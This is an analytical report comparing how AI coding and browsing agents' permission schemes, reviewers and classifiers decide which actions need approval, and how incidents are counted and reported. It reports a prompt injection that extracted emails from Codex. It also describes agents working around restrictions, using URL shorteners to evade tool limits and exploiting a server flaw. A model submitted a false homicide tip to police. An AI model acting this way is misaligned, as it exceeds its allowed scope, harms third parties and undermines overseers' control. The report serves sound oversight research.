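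A company's tolerance for interruption is easiest to see when it reverses a decision about the same actions, as OpenAI did with its July 2026 instructions for Codex's reviewer. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer raised false alarms about ordinary code uploads. It had also started to flag routine publishing of software packages as a supply-chain attack, and scripts that replace old passwords and keys as attempts to steal credentials.

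### One company, two answers on deletion

The two middle columns of the first table both come from OpenAI, but they conflict in the first row. Codex can delete a file in the project folder without a review, while OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents requires confirmation of every deletion, even one the user requested at the start. This suggests that permission rules depend on more than how bad a company thinks it is to lose a file.

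A better explanation is that the two agents delete files in different places. If Codex deletes a report that the developer has committed to version control, the developer can restore it with one command, because the sandbox keeps the version history read-only and the agent can't destroy the saved copy. OpenAI advises developers to have no uncommitted changes when they hand over a task, and to commit often so that they can go back in small steps.

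Suppose a screen-using agent deletes the same report from a shared online drive. No sandbox limits it to one folder of that drive. The website might keep deleted files for a month or not at all, so the report may be unrecoverable. Colleagues may be using it, and the tool call may show only a click. Asking the user first makes sense here even to someone who thinks losing a file is a minor nuisance.

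Codex's own rules are a stronger test of whether OpenAI cares less about deletions in its coding product, because they cover deletions in several environments. If it does, Codex should allow deletions in all of them.

| Where Codex would delete something | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| In a project folder under version control | Codex needs no approval, unless the command looks dangerous |
| In a folder without version control, using the recommended read-only mode | Codex needs approval |
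| In a folder outside the project | Codex needs approval |
| In an online service, through a tool whose maker labelled it destructive | Codex always needs approval |

The online service most closely matches the situation in OpenAI's guide, and the rule is nearly the same. Codex requires approval for a tool labelled destructive even if the maker has also labelled it read-only. Every row involves the same company and product, but the rows differ in how recoverable the file is and how far the damage reaches.

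Even for online services, the schemes still differ on who can approve an action. Codex lets a second model approve it when Auto-review is on, while the guide requires the user's approval. This is probably because a developer who leaves Codex working for hours wants fewer prompts than someone watching an agent fill in a form.

Claude Code allows a similar comparison within a single program. In Manual mode, it prompts the user before deleting a file. In acceptEdits mode, which Anthropic recommends for developers who want to review changes afterwards, it runs the delete command inside the project folder with no prompt or classifier. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the command and blocks it if it would irreversibly destroy a file that existed before the session. Anthropic presumably considers the deletion equally dangerous in all three modes, but it assumes a different amount of human attention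 in each.

The environmental explanation fits OpenAI's guide less well. The guide also advises developers to run a screen-using agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, yet it still requires confirmation for deleting local data. Isolation doesn't protect the online accounts the agent has logged in to, and OpenAI recommends it only "whenever possible", so the rules must also suit developers who skip it. But neither point explains why an agent should ask before deleting a scratch file inside a disposable virtual machine. OpenAI may have preferred a simple rule that is sometimes too strict to a complicated one that developers could misapply.

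Uncommitted work also matters because the version history can't restore it. The environment does little to protect it, yet OpenAI requires a review only if the command looks dangerous. Claude Code at least checks for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it.

OpenAI's choice probably reflects what triggers a check in its scheme and how much interruption it will tolerate. To catch every such loss, the scheme would have to examine actions inside the sandbox, where Codex does most of its work. Users who want more caution can choose the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex asks before running destructive version-control commands.

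Environment therefore explains most of the conflict in the first row, and the trigger and tolerance for interruption can explain the rest. The conflict doesn't imply that OpenAI cares more about a lost file in one product than in the other. Some other differences are harder to explain this way.

### Can a clear request license a high-risk action?

OpenAI has changed how far a user's request can lower a risk rating. Under its earlier instructions to Codex's reviewer, an explicit request for an exact action lowered the risk but was "not enough to override clear exfiltration or system-damage concerns". OpenAI then rewrote that passage in a code change, *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, so that an explicit request, or approval from a user who had learned about the concrete risk, brought the rating down to low or medium. That left almost no fixed limit. OpenAI has since added the critical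 level, which no request can override, but this limit is narrower than the original one.

People who think the user's request should determine whether an action is allowed can point out that the files and accounts usually belong to the user. The user may also know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that a backup exists. A refusal prevents little, because the user can often run the command themselves in a few seconds, and it may do harm if it leads them to give the agent full access.

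But people approve actions they don't understand, and an employee can't consent on behalf of the customers whose records are in a file. A rule without exceptions also means the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, and misjudging consent caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

Anthropic's hard deny on exfiltration only partly commits it to the second position, because users can permit these uploads by editing their settings, though not by a remark in the conversation. According to Anthropic, users can replace the built-in list of hard denies with their own, which removes the exfiltration rule unless their organisation has imposed it.

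Much of this disagreement is about what counts as good evidence of consent. Better classifiers could narrow it but wouldn't remove it entirely, because OpenAI's reviewer denies critical actions even when the user has clearly authorised them. The risk of misreading the user therefore can't be the only reason for that limit.

### Is reading ever safe in itself?

PromptArmor, a security company, says it found a prompt injection that could extract full emails from Codex, including legal and health messages. The attack worked in the default permissions mode without any action by the user. Such an attack requires the agent to read both the private messages and the attacker's instructions.

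Schemes allow reading without a check more often than any other action, and there is a good case for this. Reading doesn't change the data. Agents also read constantly, so a prompt for each read would quickly teach people to ignore prompts. If a scheme checks everything the agent sends out, it has another chance to prevent a leak. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend a first set of permissions on the basis that "reads are free".

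The opposing case is that checks on sending sometimes fail, as Anthropic's did in its March tests. Data can leave by many routes, including some the designer hasn't thought of, but an agent can't leak a message it has never read. Reading alone can also do harm. If an agent opens a colleague's medical letter, the colleague loses some privacy even if the agent never sends the letter anywhere.

Designers who generally allow reading still make exceptions. The UT Austin permissions deny access to SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers, and to any folder named "secrets". In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders, and the user can refuse all such reads from then on. But Anthropic allows the agent to read a project's .env file, which often contains passwords, and to send each credential to the service it belongs to.

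OpenAI restricts reading partly because web pages may contain prompt injections. By default, Codex searches a stored copy of the web, which reduces its exposure to injections on live pages. OpenAI requires its own staff to use this setting.

Designers still disagree about private material that the user has connected, such as a mailbox. A designer who trusts the checks on sending can let the agent search it freely, while one who doesn't will want a check on the search as well. Researchers can measure how often data gets past the checks on sending, which could settle this part of the argument, but evidence couldn't settle whether opening the colleague's letter is itself a harm.

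### Does risk belong to an action or a session?

The Model Context Protocol's four labels describe one tool at a time, but according to its blog, the risk profile is "a property of the session". A client that relied only on the labels could miss a leak that takes several harmless-looking steps, like the copied invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' example.

Claude Code's classifier takes some account of what has happened in the session. After the classifier allows a connection to a network host, Claude Code reuses that decision until new content enters the conversation, then has the classifier check the host again. By then the agent may have private data or an attacker's instructions, even though the host itself is no more dangerous. The default rules also let the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but this exception doesn't cover identical jobs created by someone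 else.

A scheme that judges whole sessions may soon apply its strict rules to everything. A mail assistant can read a stranger's message and a private one within its first minute. If the scheme then requires approval for anything that could send data out, the user has to approve every reply for the rest of the day. A list of actions that need approval is also easier to learn and audit, since people can know in advance that the agent will ask before making a payment. Some harms hardly depend on what happened earlier in the session. Permanently deleting the wrong folder is just as bad when the session contains no hostile content.

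A scheme could remove much of the conflict by judging the risk of irreversible loss from the action and the risk of a leak from the session. The schemes would still disagree about email. OpenAI's guide has the agent ask before every message, while Meta's Rule of Two calls for supervision only if the session also combines untrusted input with private data. Suppose an agent with no access to private data sends a customer the wrong delivery date. Only OpenAI's guide would have given the user a chance to catch the mistake. The schemes differ partly because Meta was writing about prompt injection, but the disagreement also depends on whether speaking for someone without asking is a harm even when no data leaks.

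### How much does harm to third parties count?

Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as blocking serious or irreversible harm "to the user or organization". OpenAI's early instructions to the reviewer stated its main objective in nearly the same words, and neither description mentions harm to anyone else.

One group of Anthropic's block rules covers actions that affect others, but most of its examples involve people who share a repository or a computing cluster with the user. Some of its privacy rules also protect people outside that group. For example, if a service returns live personal data, such as a customer's email address, the agent can't put it in a pull request unless the user has named both the details and the recipient.

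Apache Magpie, a project of the non-commercial Apache Software Foundation, protects maintainers from a much smaller harm, unwanted notifications. One of its guards, which a user can override, stops an agent from posting a comment that notifies anyone except the person who opened the pull request or issue. Nothing in OpenAI's or Anthropic's published lists would block a comment because of whom it notifies.

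There is strong reason for a permission scheme to give some weight to harm to third parties, who never see the approval prompt and can't accept the risk or correct the mistake. The user who approves the action may lose nothing if it goes wrong. Small harms can also add up, for example if a million agents each send one unwanted email.

The argument for leaving third parties out is that a permission scheme is only meant to keep an agent within its user's wishes. Laws, websites' own rules and the model's training can protect everyone else. A reviewer that weighed third parties' interests might obstruct legitimate requests, such as complaining to a landlord or cancelling a supplier's contract. It would also know very little about the landlord or the supplier.

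OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that it takes this narrower view. The company tells developers of screen-using agents to follow its usage policies, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the model is trained to obey policy. But those protections can fail, and if a user clearly requests an action that would harm only an outsider, Auto-review's stated aim gives the reviewer no reason to object.

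### Are all the differences commercial?

A sceptic could find all of this too charitable. Vendors earn money when people use their agents, and permission prompts drive people away. On this view, each company sets its thresholds at what customers will tolerate, then justifies them on safety grounds.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. OpenAI says "low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless". Trębacz and colleagues promote Auto-review partly by saying that with it, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. OpenAI also withdrew its stricter reviewer instructions within days. Commercial pressure might also explain the company's two rules on deletion. OpenAI risks losing customers if Codex asks for approval too often, but when OpenAI advises other companies to add prompts, those companies take that risk.

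Codex's rules for connected tools count against that explanation. Codex always needs approval to use a tool labelled destructive, even though this step makes OpenAI's own product less convenient to use.

Anthropic, too, has loosened some rules and tightened others. One release let the agent push code to most branches of the user's repository by default, but also extended to every branch a check for changes that would send secrets elsewhere when they run. Anthropic has also added rules that interrupt paying customers when the agent tries to disable security tests or to clear shared temporary folders by pattern instead of by name.

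Leaks and lost files also drive customers away, as the sceptic can reply. But this makes the theory compatible with both stricter and looser rules, so it can't predict which a company will choose.

Designers with nothing to sell also write very different rules. UT Austin's starter permissions, meant for people configuring their first coding agent, ban force-pushing. The Apache guard, meant for projects whose maintainers receive a lot of comments, limits whom an agent may notify. Differences in environment and threat explain the different rules without any commercial motive. These two examples show that schemes would differ without commercial pressure, but not how much that pressure matters to vendors. It probably affects vendors' schemes most through tolerance for interruption.

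### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for.

| If a difference comes from | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Trigger | It disappears when both reviewers have to judge the same action |
| Environment | It disappears when both agents have the same access, backups and network limits |
| Threat in view | Each scheme is better at stopping the threat its designers prepared for |
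| Tolerance for interruption | It disappears when both schemes block the same share of harmless actions |
| Judgement of harm | It survives all of these adjustments |
| Commercial pressure | Thresholds change after complaints or lost sales more than after harmful incidents |

Researchers could run much of this test now. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's instructions, and the add-on for the coding agent Pi applies a version of them to every shell command without a sandbox. Researchers could give that reviewer and Claude Code's classifier the same few hundred deletions, half of them recoverable, with the same user requests. If both allowed the recoverable deletions and stopped the others, the conflicting cells in the first table would not be evidence of different values. If one repeatedly allowed deletions that lost a day's uncommitted work and the other stopped them, at the same false-positive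 rate, a real disagreement about harm would be much more likely.

Comparing only the schemes' verdicts could be misleading, because two reviewers can rate an action differently and still respond in the same way, as AgentTrust's results suggest. The schemes' designers could therefore rate how bad each loss would be before choosing a response. Adding cases in which the user clearly authorises an action that harms only a third party would show how much weight each scheme gives to such harm.

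Commercial pressure is harder to study from outside. Release notes record when a rule changed but seldom give the reason. Outsiders would need companies to disclose whether each change followed an incident, a run of complaints or a fall in use.

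## What the differences cost auditors, policymakers and users

Even if designers mostly agree about which actions are dangerous, other people have to deal with the differences between their schemes. Auditors compare products, officials read incident reports, companies run agents from several vendors, and users switch between agents. Nobody seems to have measured how much money or time these people lose because of the differences, or how many accidents result. There is evidence on some narrower points, such as whether published safety figures are comparable and how carefully users say they review actions, but claims about most of the other problems rest on argument rather than measurement.

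### Why published miss rates can't be ranked

An auditor can't use the published figures alone to tell whether Claude Code's classifier or Codex's Auto-review is better at stopping overeager actions, because the figures measure different things. Anthropic published a miss rate of 17%, while OpenAI published a recall of 90.3%, which is a miss rate of 9.7%.

Anthropic tested real actions, OpenAI tested synthetic ones, and each company decided in its own way which cases were dangerous. The two reviewers also have different triggers.

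An auditor can make either company look better by choosing which results to compare:

| Results compared | Anthropic's misses | OpenAI's misses | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, real for Anthropic and synthetic for OpenAI | 17% | 9.7% | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's synthetic exfiltration attempts and OpenAI's selected prompt injections | 5.7% | 0.7% | OpenAI |
| The same exfiltration attempts and all of OpenAI's prompt injections | 5.7% | 9.8% | Anthropic |

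The last two rows differ only in OpenAI's list of attack types, and the longer list raised the same reviewer's miss rate by 9.1 percentage points. The two companies' miss rates on overeager actions differ by less, 7.3 points. Chance could also explain that gap, because Anthropic's 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate as low as 9%.

Differences in which actions trigger a check can also reverse a ranking. For example, two agents under different schemes might each attempt 100 dangerous actions. One scheme examines 90 of them and misses 20% of those, so 28 get through, including the 10 it never examined. The other examines only 60 and misses 10% of those, so 46 get through. The second scheme has the lower miss rate but lets more dangerous actions run. Whether it is less safe depends on how much damage those actions can do, which a sandbox may limit.

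The published figures are still useful for comparisons within one test, such as Anthropic's results with and without its classifier's second stage.

### Seven denials out of how many?

Percentages also depend on what a company divides by. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review examined 720 and denied 7. Those denials are about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

Trębacz and colleagues publish two approval rates, 99.1% for a separate sample of requests to leave the sandbox and 99.93% for all actions. Both are legitimate, since the rate for reviewed requests describes how the reviewer behaves and the rate for all actions describes how often it obstructs the agent's work.

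Either rate can change even if the reviewer doesn't. If OpenAI let the sandbox access a few more websites, 500 harmless requests might no longer need review. The same 7 denials would then be 3.2% of the remaining 220 requests, and the reviewer would look three times as strict. If the agent instead read another 10,000 files inside the sandbox, the denials would fall to 0.035% of all actions.

OpenAI's 0.07% counts every denial, including correct ones, while Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% counts only harmless actions that the classifier blocked. An auditor therefore can't conclude from these figures that Claude Code obstructs users almost six times as often. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its 10,000 tool calls include those that normally skip the classifier. If only 2,000 of them would have reached it, the roughly 40 false alarms would be 2% of reviewed calls.

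The arithmetic shows that auditors can't rank the products on these figures, but it doesn't show that anyone has bought a worse product as a result. Some experts consider the wider problem important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and related fields. Participants ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. The paper's agenda also includes harmonised terminology, but not among the ten most important priorities.

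These rankings are expert opinion. Some authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, or Watertight AI, which builds tools for overseeing agents. They disclose that both companies could benefit from the recommendations. RAND, the research organisation involved, had independent reviewers check for bias.

### Incident reports with different words and units

Policymakers have a similar problem when they try to count what has gone wrong. In autumn 2026, AI companies published several accounts of agents doing things they should not have done:

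| Disclosure | Description | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 9 September | "Unauthorized access" to other organisations' systems | Four incidents |
| OpenAI, September | "Unexpected or concerning" behaviour | Six reports |
| Anthropic, 9 October | "Unintended" actions | Four categories of behaviour |
| Anthropic, 23 October | "Unsanctioned" actions in a UK government test | Nine of 43 test runs |

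Adding these numbers would be meaningless because a single run can contain several actions, and a category can contain several incidents. The terms also differ. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses "unsanctioned" to mean beyond the intended scope of the test, so an action can be unsanctioned without breaking any stated limit.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report of 9 October, uses these categories:

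- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on the agent's tool for fetching pages

The form category describes what the agent did to the outside world, while the others mostly describe how it got past an obstacle. An official could not tell from the category names how often agents change other people's data. For example, reading paid data changes nothing on the server, but running commands there might.

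Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but the missing information makes the company's severity ratings hard to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), in one case a model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands. This sounds much like unauthorised access, yet Anthropic rated the October cases as significantly less severe than those it reported in September.

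Severity thresholds also affect what a company reports from a search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found no further cases of "similar or worse severity". A policymaker can't infer from this that there were no less severe cases.

### The false police tip

The best-documented case in the October report began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam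 and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The press reported that the company told the police on 7 October, but Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. It published its report the next day. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. OpenAI's guide for screen-using agents would have required confirmation before the model sent the tip, because it covers submitting anything to a third party. Singapore's guidance would class the tip as an irreversible communication. But under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that submits such forms could count as non-destructive,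 since it adds a record and deletes nothing. An official who searched incident records for "destructive" actions could therefore miss the case.

### What the reporting laws count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury
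- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

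New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach but sets a 72-hour deadline.

California's definition sorts incidents mainly by their consequences, so deleting a hospital's records and sending a false order to a pharmacy would fall under the same heading if each injured someone. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report does not have to classify the action, so officials who wanted to group reports by action would have to read the descriptions and choose the categories themselves.

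The false police tip would not qualify, because it injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk. The other October cases probably wouldn't either. Using shortened web addresses to evade a tool's limits comes closest to subverting controls, but it would also have to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI standards centre, described Anthropic's disclosure as voluntary.

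Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted towards the deadline. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one that ran from discovery.

Under a law this narrow, regulators will hear about few of the mistaken deletions, messages and uploads that permission schemes are meant to prevent, so they will learn little about which of those actions go wrong most often. The narrow definition does spare officials from having to read large numbers of trivial reports. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the second stage found only the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

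### Translating one vendor's ratings into another's

A company that runs several vendors' agents may want a single record of their risky actions. Suppose one vendor rates actions as low, medium, high or critical, while the company's record has room only for "risky" or "not risky". If the company later needs the four levels again, it has to guess them. For 100 imaginary actions, the result might be:

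| Original rating | Number of actions | Label in the company's record | Rating after translating back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | Not risky | Low |
| Medium | 25 | Not risky | Low |
| High | 12 | Risky | High |
| Critical | 3 | Risky | High |

After the round trip, 28 of the 100 ratings are wrong. No other way of converting the two labels back would get more of them right, because the record no longer contains the information needed to do so. The errors that turn three critical actions into high-risk ones matter more than others, because Codex lets a user authorise high-risk actions but not critical ones. Converting every "risky" label to critical would avoid this, but would also stop users from authorising the 12 high-risk actions.

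Vendors may also set different thresholds for what counts as risky. For the same work, a vendor that counts only high and critical actions might report 15 risky actions, while one that also counts medium actions might report 40. A manager who compared the totals might restrict the second vendor's agent even though it had behaved no differently.

A record of only "allowed" and "blocked" also omits how dangerous each action was. Codex's reviewer can rate an action as both dangerous and clearly authorised, but if the company records only "allowed", the deletion of a customer database looks the same as a spelling correction. An investigator could not use that record to find every dangerous action, including the authorised ones.

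These losses follow from the arithmetic, but how often companies suffer them is unknown. Many developers have a reason to compare agents, because they use more than one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 91.1% used at least two.

### How users handle approval requests

Wu and colleagues ran the survey in August and September 2026. They recruited people through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing duplicates, suspected bots, and responses that failed attention checks or were completed too quickly. The respondents lived in 25 countries, almost two-thirds of them in the United States. They were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they described their own habits, so the percentages may not hold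 for developers in general.

The survey's respondents reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes to files, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review.

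Developers who knew about past incidents weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users may have other habits the survey didn't measure, and some developers may watch the agent closely after approving its actions.

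Approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, since the action may be familiar or harmless. But only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so few had a record that would let them catch an error later.

This is measured evidence that users often don't examine what they approve, but not that differences between permission schemes are the cause. Wu and colleagues didn't compare users of different agents, test whether people knew their agent's rules, or ask about allowlists, which let certain actions run without a prompt. A developer whose agent prompts for every command and one whose agent prompts twice a day could both answer "often", though the first may have approved a hundred times as many actions without examining them. The survey answers are therefore hard to compare across agents, because each scheme determines which actions its users are asked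 about.

The differences could plausibly harm users if experience with one agent gives them false confidence in another. Salerno and colleagues found that familiarity with an agent is one factor software practitioners consider when deciding whether to grant permission. Someone used to Codex may expect commands to have no internet access, then switch to Claude Code without turning on its optional sandbox. Someone used to Claude Code's classifier may expect a check on shell commands that Codex runs inside its sandbox without review. A researcher could test for this false confidence by asking people to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do without permission, but neither study did.

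Users haven't clearly asked for uniform rules either. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people grant agents more autonomy, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Consistency between vendors was not among the main themes. The question wasn't about switching agents, though, so this is only weak evidence that the differences don't bother people.

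### The benefits of different schemes

Differences can also protect people, because one scheme may catch what another misses. If every vendor copied one scheme, all would share its gaps. Codex's sandbox can stop a command from uploading passwords even if an AI reviewer would have approved the command. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, while Codex may let the same command run without review.

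The false police tip is a real example. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions in that test had no entry for ordinary form submissions, but OpenAI's guide did. If every company had used Anthropic's list, none of their agents would have had a rule against sending the tip.

Different checks protect most when the same action has to pass both. Suppose one reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and another misses 9.7%. If their errors are unrelated, only about 1.6% of dangerous actions get past both. If the weaker reviewer also misses every action that the better one misses, 9.7% get through, the same as with the better reviewer alone. The published tests don't show where between these two figures the combined miss rate of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers would fall, because the companies tested them on different actions.

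Reviewers probably share some errors. Most of the unauthorised actions in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' tests of coding agents broke rules that nobody had stated, and a second reviewer with the same information could only guess at those rules. Reviewers are more likely to catch different failures when they examine different evidence. Anthropic argues, for example, that blocking dangerous actions complements monitoring a model's reasoning, because a model can hide its intentions in its reasoning but reveal them in its actions, or the reverse.

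However, when a company uses several vendors, each action usually still goes through only one vendor's checks. If half of the developers use Claude Code and half use Codex, a dangerous action in Codex meets only Codex's scheme. Using both does make it less likely that a new attack exposes all the developers at once. Suppose each scheme has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to the attack, independently of the other. With one scheme, there is a 10% chance that all the developers are exposed. With two, there is a 1% chance that all are exposed and an 18% chance that half are. On average, 10% of developers are exposed either way.

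In July 2026, OpenAI's faulty reviewer instructions disrupted Codex for four days but didn't affect Claude Code, so a company with both could have moved urgent work to Claude Code. If all vendors had relied on the same reviewer, the mistake would have affected them all.

Independent reviewers can help in the same way by looking for failures. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed some transcripts in which its models had internet access. It noticed them in August only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found an incident from January. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found and reported the unsanctioned actions in its own test.

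Vendors could use the same words for the same action and still keep the benefits of their different schemes, which come from different triggers, evidence and safeguards. Most of the problems for auditors and policymakers come from incompatible labels and ways of counting. However, shared labels could also affect safeguards, because designers who start from a shared list may neglect whatever it leaves out.

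## Would a shared vocabulary help, and what should it contain

A "common vocabulary" for agents' actions could mean sharing any of four things:

| What designers share | Example for one email | What each designer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the action | It sends a contract to someone outside the company | How serious that is and what to do about it |
| Risk levels | High | What to do about high-risk actions |
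| Required responses | Ask the user first | Almost nothing |
| A log format | Fields for the request, the decision and the reason | Everything except how to record it |

If every vendor adopted the same required responses, they would lose the differences that let one scheme catch what another misses. Vendors can share facts or a log format without losing those differences, because each can keep its own rules.

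Five questions would cover most of the facts that the main schemes rely on:

- What does the action change, and whose is it?
- Who can undo it, how, and until when?
- What data leaves, and who receives it?
- Does it widen anyone's access?
- Does it spend money or commit the user to something?

Each question passes a test that the Model Context Protocol blog proposes for new labels, because the answer would change how at least one existing scheme treats an action.

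### Why facts are easier to agree on than risk levels

People can test a label that states a fact, such as whether an action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five classes by how recoverable their effects are, and they tested some of their own entries. They had listed a tool that commits code to a Git repository as fully restorable, because a standard command undoes a commit. The command worked in ordinary cases, but when the user was halfway through merging two branches, it restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge. The entry therefore needed a condition. No experiment could show whether the same commit was "medium" or "high" risk, because that depends on how much someone cares about the lost record.

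A risk level also combines several facts into one number. The scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) runs from 1 to 5 and reflects an action's scope, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. Level 3 covers both reading sensitive data and making lasting changes. An administrator who sees only "level 3" can't tell whether to prevent a leak or make a backup.

People given the same facts often disagree about the right response. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students read 156 short scenarios, such as an agent moving a file to the trash, and decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.54 out of 1 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. In *The Saturation Trap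 and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used one rubric to decide which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Repeated human ratings of how risky an agent's tool calls had been, on a four-point scale, matched exactly 91.5% of the time. The figure isn't corrected for chance, so it could be high partly because most of the calls were obviously safe. But it suggests that people can agree on risk levels when few cases are borderline.

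Applying a rule is comparatively easy once both the rule and the facts are written down. Pochampally gave three AI models cases in which a written policy determined the right answer, and their accuracy ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about which rule to adopt, and designers can share the facts while still disagreeing about the rule.

### One force-push, two decisions

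Suppose Lena tells her coding agent to "bring my branch up to date and push it". Her colleague Tomás has added two commits to the same branch, and Lena's copy doesn't have them. The agent rewrites the branch's history on Lena's computer, and the server rejects an ordinary push because the two histories no longer match. The agent then proposes a force-push, which would replace the server's version of the branch with Lena's. The agent's software has already saved a copy of the server's version.

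A record of the facts might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does it change, and whose is it? | It replaces a shared branch and removes two of Tomás's commits from it |
| Who can undo it, how, and until when? | Lena, from the saved copy, until someone else pushes to the branch |
| What data leaves, and who receives it? | Lena's code goes to the company's own server, where the same people can read it as before |
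| Does it widen anyone's access? | No |
| Does it spend money or commit the user? | No |

The time limit in the second row matters because restoring the saved copy would erase any work Tomás pushes after the force-push. When Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file, restoring a snapshot of the whole file destroyed the later work in all eight cases where someone had edited the file since.

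Suppose two companies apply different rules to this record. Scheme D allows any change that the user can undo without help, and requires approval for the rest. Scheme E requires approval before the agent removes another person's work, even if it is easy to restore, and blocks the removal if nobody can restore it.

| Situation | Scheme D | Scheme E |
|---|---|---|
| The push removes Tomás's commits, and Lena has a saved copy | Allow | Ask |
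| Only Tomás has a copy | Ask | Ask |
| Nobody has a copy | Ask | Block |
| The push removes only Lena's own commits, and she has a saved copy | Allow | Allow |

The designers of both schemes could accept every line of the record. In the first row, they disagree about whether an agent needs permission to remove a colleague's work when the user can restore it. The record makes this difference in values easy to find. In the second row, the rules differ but the outcome is the same.

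A single "destructive" label would apply in all four situations, so a scheme that relied on it couldn't tell them apart.

### What an auditor would add

The facts describe what the force-push would do. An auditor also has to know who authorised it, what the scheme decided and why. If Lena's company used scheme E, the rest of the record might be:

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Bring my branch up to date and push it" | The agent's software |
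| Exact request | Force-push to the branch "checkout-page", replacing commit 4e1 with commit 9c7 | The agent's software |
| Rules applied | Scheme E, version 12 | The agent's software |
| Decision and reason | Ask, because the push removes another person's commits | The agent's software |
| Approval | Lena, at 14:02, for this branch and these two commits | The company's sign-in service |
| Result | Branch replaced at 14:03 | The code server |

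The last column is there because an agent's own log is weak evidence about the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues approvals had no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a person had approved it. The agent's signed log listed three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway had recorded four from the same account.

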